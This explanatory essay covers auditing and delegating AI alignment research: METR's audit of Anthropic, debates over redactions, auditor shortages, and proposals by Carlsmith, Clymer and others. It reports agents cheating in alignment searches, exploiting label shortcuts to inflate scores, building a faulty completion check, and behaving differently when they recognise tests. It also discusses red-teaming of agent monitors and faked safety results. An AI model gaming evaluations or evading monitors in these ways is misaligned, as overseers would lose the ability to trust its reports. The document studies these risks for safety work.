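The closest thing to planted-error tests inside AI companies is red-teaming of the systems that monitor their agents. In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had carried out a similar exercise at OpenAI. These exercises test whether a monitor notices an agent doing something forbidden. No company seems to have published a comparable test of how well it detects wrong research.

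### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic in November 2026 is probably the best current example of a deep outside audit, although it examined the speed of Anthropic's research, not whether its alignment research was correct. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. At 40 hours a week, that is about 1,100 hours on essentially one question, slightly more than experts would need to examine all 635 flagged outputs without help.

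Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes data on several stages of training, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model. METR also had some financial independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

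Publication was much more restricted. Anthropic could redact anything non-public, while METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR could share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the evidence that METR couldn't describe publicly included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

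That reason is plausible, and publishing ways to speed up AI development could itself be harmful. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. The evidence it could publish is inconclusive. METR estimates 1.9 times the historical rate, but Bot Mutiny reports that other choices of method would give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers gives 1.4.

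Anthropic also had some control over the scope. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), by contrast, was based solely on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted parts of the review, but it made no redactions. Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and expect different terms in future. It was close to a paper-level review of an AI scientist's work, and less deep than the audit of the question about research speed,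 which is easier to measure.

### Should the evidence be public?

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks outsiders will generally have to trust that evaluators aren't lying, but shouldn't have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. Publishing the evidence also makes it harder for a company to hire a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing. Cotra admits that METR falls short of this ideal. Its report on the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, described the method but didn't include the prompts or code, both of which an artifact auditor would want.

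Cotra also doubts that auditing safety claims is the most urgent task, because companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. An auditor can check whether a probe scored 95%, but can't check a claim like "our safeguards are adequate" until someone says what evidence would count against it. So a lab that wants a useful audit also has to state its claims precisely enough that evidence could disprove them.

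If the evidence has to stay secret, a second evaluator with the same access could at least check the first one's interpretation. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask companies to bring in several organisations and let them explain publicly where they disagree. The signatories also want evaluators to have full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's right to redact. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting a report at all, but wants the US Congress to obtain the full version, by subpoena if necessary.

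Anthropic has moved some way towards these demands. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the METR team had six people and that Anthropic could still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

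### Too few auditors, and no published audit rates

A shortage of experts may limit auditing more than a shortage of money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. If ten results that were decisive for safety each got as much attention as METR gave to Anthropic's research speed, the work would take about 11,000 hours. At $150 an hour, that would cost $1.65 million, a small amount for a company that trains frontier models. It would also occupy five or six full-time experts for a year.

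*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the skills to staff the independent auditing bodies that lawmakers have in mind. A Massachusetts proposal, for example, would give auditors advance access to models and the power to question companies. Training enough auditors may take longer than many people realise. Their skills may also become outdated quickly, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them (Krywko, *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). Auditors of alignment research would need to know the subject well enough to recognise a bad inference, and most people who can do that already work in alignment. A lab that moved them to auditing would get less research from humans but might get more reliable research from its AI agents.

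No AI company appears to publish how much of its internal alignment research anyone audits, or what the audits find, so it is hard to say how many more auditors the labs need. The closest figure is the 2.4% cheating rate in the alignment searches, which comes from one research project and doesn't cover honest errors.

A company could report how many research outputs its agents produced in a given period, what share received an artifact audit, how many errors the auditors confirmed, and how well the same auditors did on planted errors. It could report separately on the results that went into a safety decision, since an average over routine work would reveal little about them. These totals would barely help competitors build better models, so the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions wouldn't apply.

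## Which alignment work do researchers think can be delegated?

The main proposals for delegation agree that agents can run experiments that produce a reliable score. They differ on what must happen before agents choose the score themselves or decide what the results mean for the safety of the next model.

### Experiments with a score

Wen and colleagues are the most confident. After their agents beat the human baseline on the weak-to-strong problem, they concluded that automated research is "already practical" on problems whose outcomes can be graded. They want to delegate this work so that the few available researchers can spend their time on vaguer questions, which need human judgement more. The pseudonymous frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, would give such tasks even to untrusted AIs, since anyone can check the final score. One task frmsaul suggests is the auditing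 game, in which the player looks for a flaw that someone has deliberately trained into a model.

The error record supports this position as long as the number comes from data that the agents haven't had a chance to exploit. To prevent shortcuts in the coding task, Wen and colleagues balanced right and wrong solutions at every level of difficulty, so that an agent couldn't guess the label from the difficulty alone. They also collected solutions from several language models, so that no single model's style would dominate. The second precaution let the agents guess a solution's label from which model had written it. An untrusted AI could do the same, and its final number would look excellent.

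Chen, Wen and Kirchner argue that their search for fixes to ten alignment failures was comparatively safe to automate, because each fix is tested on an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human. But people still had to judge that these benchmarks measure deception or sycophancy, and a separate audit of the deception methods found that higher scores brought no further benefit among the top-ranked methods. Delegating this work removes human judgement from the individual experiments, which makes the choice of benchmark even more important.

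### When agents design the evaluations too

Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move to finding metrics, data and models that agents can optimise against without overfitting. An obvious next step is to have agents do this too.

Agents have already designed small evaluations of their own work, and done it poorly. Claude Fable 5, for example, designed a faulty check that its experiments had finished. A lab could at least have a different agent, preferably one built on a different model, design the evaluation.

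People can also test an evaluation before anyone optimises against it, by training some models to have a known flaw and checking whether the evaluation distinguishes them from unchanged models. This turns part of evaluation design into another task with a score, so agents could do much of that part. But someone still has to judge how realistic the planted flaws are, and an evaluation that works well on today's models may fail once an agent has spent 48 hours trying to score highly on it.

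Wen and colleagues hope that progress on learning from weak teachers will eventually help with research that has no score. People who can only partly judge conceptual research are also weak teachers, so a general method might let them train an agent whose judgement is better than theirs. However, Wen and colleagues could measure their agents' success only because they had the correct labels. Nobody has such labels for conceptual research, so it would be hard to tell whether the method had worked.

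### Judging the research or the researcher

Carlsmith starts from the fact that people rarely judge a piece of work on its content alone. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can try to follow the physics, which is output-focused evaluation, or look at the peer review process and the reputations of the professors who wrote it, which is process-focused evaluation. Most judgements mix the two. A detective might believe an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi from a much cleverer suspect would be weaker evidence.

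When researchers review a colleague's paper, they usually assume the colleague was trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, so they have to examine its output more closely. An artifact audit does this for one project. Many audits together show how often a system's work holds up, which can also be evidence about the process that produced the work.

Such a record is useful only if the system behaves similarly on the next task. Carlsmith suggests studying whether it does. For example, researchers could train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, check it on difficulty 2, and use the result to estimate how it will do on difficulty 3, where they can't check the answers. The gap between Claude Opus 4.8's results with and without a score is a reason to be cautious about such estimates.

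Carlsmith then divides research by how people can check it:

- In "number-go-up" work, the main question is whether a metric improved.
- In "normal science", people judge experiments and interpretations, but they can test them with further experiments or check the mathematics.
- In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to think about the arguments and debate them.

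Carlsmith distinguishes conceptual research from normal science by how the work can be checked, not by how much thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't count it as conceptual research because physicists could test its predictions. Much alignment research is normal science by this definition, including most model organism experiments. Threat models, overall strategies and safety cases are often conceptual.

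Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, also separates empirical from conceptual research, and adds a third type, direct alignment work. This means making a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by writing its training data. Claude Sonnet 5 did this when it created training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Cotton-Barratt wants to track the three types separately, partly because subtle misalignment in the automated system could do different amounts of damage in each. For example, flawed training data can go straight into the next model, while someone has to believe a flawed paper before it does harm.

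### Empirical research first

Carlsmith proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to find better ways to check conceptual research. Humans have a good record of judging empirical science and a much weaker one in philosophy or long-range forecasting, where experts can disagree for centuries. Agents that do good empirical work could run thousands of experiments on oversight methods, such as debate between AIs.

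These experiments need questions with known answers. Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach the same results with the model's help. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an oversight method helps people find mistakes they missed on their own. They could also run a similar test with forecasts of events that happened after the model's training data ends.

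The weak point is that a study of an oversight method is itself research that needs checking. If agents do the study, it can contain any of the errors that auditors have found in AI scientists' papers. Post-hoc selection would be especially harmful here. Suppose agents try 40 oversight methods, each of which really catches 70% of flaws, and test each one on a different set of 100 planted flaws. The best of the 40 will on average appear to catch about

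0.70 + 2.16 × √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.80

where 2.16 is roughly how many standard deviations the highest of 40 random results lies above the mean. A lab that used the winner to check 200 flawed outputs would expect to miss 40 flaws but would really miss 60. It would carry that false confidence into everything the method approved.

People could run a test themselves with a fresh set of planted flaws, which would correct this particular mistake, so the reasoning isn't hopelessly circular. Carlsmith adds that developers don't need to do lots of physics to build an AI that can do physics, and likewise may not need many conceptual advances to build one that can do conceptual alignment research. That seems right, but it doesn't help decide whether a method that works on string theory will also work for judging whether a model is scheming. More experiments can inform this decision, but part of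 it remains conceptual. Carlsmith accepts that even the safety case for an automated alignment researcher would be partly a conceptual project.

Critics of Carlsmith's essay also pointed out that a problem an AI reports is much easier to check than its claim that there are no problems. If an agent says that a paper ignores some possibility, a person can usually see whether it does, but if the agent says the paper is complete, the person has to search for gaps alone. Carlsmith replied that capabilities research faces a similar difficulty, so companies will have strong commercial reasons to solve it. But a commercial incentive works best where mistakes eventually become obvious, as when a training run fails, and a missing threat model might not become obvious until much too late.

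The audits support Carlsmith's view that people can judge empirical work. In the two shadow evaluations, experts could identify the papers' flaws, but the agents couldn't fix them. So for open-ended empirical research, the quality of the agents' work was a more immediate obstacle than the difficulty of judging it.

### Handing over completely

A lab can delegate a lot of work without giving up control. In a 2025 proposal, Clymer asks when developers could go further and let AI complete the remaining safety work without meaningful human oversight. Bowkis and colleagues name this proposal as one inspiration for their model.

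Clymer defines handover as the point when AI does most of a company's internal AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. Developers could reach this point without anyone deciding to hand over. If agents completed 10,000 four-hour research tasks a day, a person might still have to approve each deployment, but would have no real chance of noticing faked safety results.

Clymer doesn't require the AI to be safe in absolute terms, only that handing over be safer than keeping people in charge. Two conditions together would be enough. First, the agents must be more capable than the people they replace in every way that matters for the task. Researchers would work with them for several months and test them on problems such as rediscovering safety results from 2024 that developers had removed from the training data. Second, the agents must be about as safe as they appear,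 and stay that way until they finish. Clymer gives four arguments that could support this second condition:

- Tests show that the agents are roughly aligned and not faking it, and the agents will work to stay aligned.
- Even if they are misaligned, monitoring and other safeguards run by AIs will stop them from causing harm.
- AIs working under close supervision have already studied the decision so thoroughly that more supervised research would hardly change the answer.
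- The agents have incentives to behave well, much as human employees do.

Clymer expects the first condition to be fairly easy to establish, because it requires only watching what the agents do. The audits suggest this is too optimistic. Over several months, colleagues would learn only about the errors they noticed, and auditors who see only finished papers miss most flaws. A trial period would need artifact audits and planted errors to reveal much about the errors colleagues missed.

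The argument that agents would keep each other aligned also depends on the assumption that they won't all go wrong in the same circumstances. Models make correlated errors on factual questions, which doesn't refute the assumption because factual errors aren't the same as misaligned goals. But a lab would need evidence for the assumption before relying on agents to correct one another.

### Harder tests before delegation

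Bowkis and colleagues think agents first have to perform hard-to-supervise tasks reliably, because a safety assessment depends on those tasks and a serious mistake may leave no second chance. They doubt that this ability will emerge from more training on tasks with clear answers. Models' skill at writing is not good evidence that it will, because people can judge writing fairly easily and so can train models on it directly.

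Training on a related, easier task has a similar limitation. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations and hope that it learns to design better ones. But if the existing evaluations don't measure honesty, the agent will learn to predict something other than honesty.

Bowkis and colleagues propose measuring the ability with problems whose answers someone already knows. Some would come from completed research that is too recent for the model to have seen. The agent would receive a project's notes, code and intermediate documents and continue the work, and researchers would compare its results with the human team's. Other problems would be questions that specialists can judge easily but non-specialists can't. Specialists would supply the answers, and researchers would measure how much an oversight method helps non-specialists. Bowkis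 and colleagues also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with AI help.

The two shadow evaluations resemble the first kind of test, and both ended in failure. A larger trial would be affordable. Ruling out a serious failure rate of 5% or more would take 59 projects with no serious failures, according to the sampling formula for audits. With a budget of $3,000 and two days of expert review per project, the trial would cost $177,000 plus GPU time and require about 118 days of expert labour. Finding 59 suitable unpublished projects might be harder than paying for the trial.

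Passing such a test would still leave some doubt, because every question in it is one that some human expert can answer, and the method might fail on a question that no one can. But an agent that does badly on questions experts can answer is clearly not ready for questions they can't, so these tests are most useful for showing when to refuse delegation.

### Can an AI judge values?

Some critics doubt that anyone can safely automate the evaluation of a model's values, however well the AI does on other research. An agent can easily test whether a model breaks a rule that people have written down. But there is no independent standard for judging an agent's decision about what should count as misaligned behaviour, so people could check that decision only if they already knew the answer they wanted from the agent.

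If a model doesn't tell a frightened patient the odds of survival until the patient asks, one evaluator might call this deception and another tact. Re-running code won't show which is right. If an agent judges thousands of such cases and developers train the next model on its decisions, the agent's judgement becomes part of that model's values.

The best reply is that people can delegate judgement without being able to verify every decision. Scientists rely on results that they have no time to reproduce, and governments let officials interpret rules in cases that the rules don't cover. These arrangements work reasonably well because others can challenge and correct decisions. An AI evaluator would apply and refine principles that people had chosen, so it wouldn't have to invent values. It would mainly need to handle unclear cases predictably, and people would need to be able to correct it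 when it goes wrong.

This reply is fairly convincing for mistakes that people can discover in time. It is weaker if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, because evaluators who can't see how the model normally behaves can't find the mistakes they are supposed to correct. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, declined to give a formal alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model often remarked that it was being tested, which made its good behaviour weak evidence of alignment.

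### The risk of refusing AI help

Waiting until AI research becomes more reliable, as these objections might suggest, could leave people less time to solve the same safety problems, because the systems that do alignment research also do capabilities research, and only the capabilities research might get faster. Carlsmith considers this risk the main reason to automate alignment research at all. At the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, progress that once took two years on clearly defined tasks now takes less than 13 months.

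The argument shows that refusing AI help is risky, but not that the help is good enough to prevent false confidence. The alternative is to slow down capabilities research, and Carlsmith thinks extra time would be extremely valuable even if automation succeeds.

Anthropic's chief executive has also called for a slowdown. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. A November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. It proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing, and a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to improve future ones.

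Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, according to the text quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). The wait applies only to capabilities research, so alignment researchers could use the model straight away. Häggström considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company is also delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

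The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that this training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) says this figure is probably slightly too low. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence, so its result isn't independent evidence.

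The training delay may be worth more than two or three days to the people securing and aligning that model, because they get six more weeks. But METR needed eleven weeks to assess a single question about Anthropic's research. A 90-day wait, unlike a 14-day one, would leave time for one audit of that depth before a new model joined capabilities research. Lifland wants to go much further and pause AI research and development while governments negotiate an international slowdown, since reaching very low risk would probably take many years even with AI doing some of the safety research.

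### How the positions compare

Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues both expect conceptual judgements to be the hardest part of alignment research to delegate, and both want to test oversight methods on questions with known answers. They differ mainly in how much they expect successful empirical research to help with the rest. None of these authors names an audit result that would settle the matter, so the last column of the table is inferred from their arguments.

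| Position | What to delegate now | Evidence needed to delegate more | Audit finding that should change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Research with a measurable outcome | Metrics that agents can optimise without overfitting | The agents' methods usually fail on entirely new datasets |
| Carlsmith | Empirical research, before conceptual research | Oversight methods that work where the answer is known | Experts can't reliably tell good empirical alignment papers from bad ones |
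| Clymer | Supervised research, but not full control | Agents that outperform the people they replace and are as safe as they appear | Agents that impressed colleagues for months turn out to have made many unnoticed errors |
| Bowkis and colleagues | Crisp tasks, with people making the important judgements | Reliable performance on hard-to-supervise tasks | Agents match human teams on dozens of completed projects, including the conclusions they draw |
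| Critics of automated value evaluation | Tests of rules that people have written | Predictable decisions in unclear cases, and a way to correct them | Evaluators' decisions hold up when models can't tell that they are being tested |
| Lifland | Possibly some safety research, during a much longer slowdown | High confidence in how to build superhuman AI safely | Agents solve central alignment problems quickly, and independent experts confirm the solutions |
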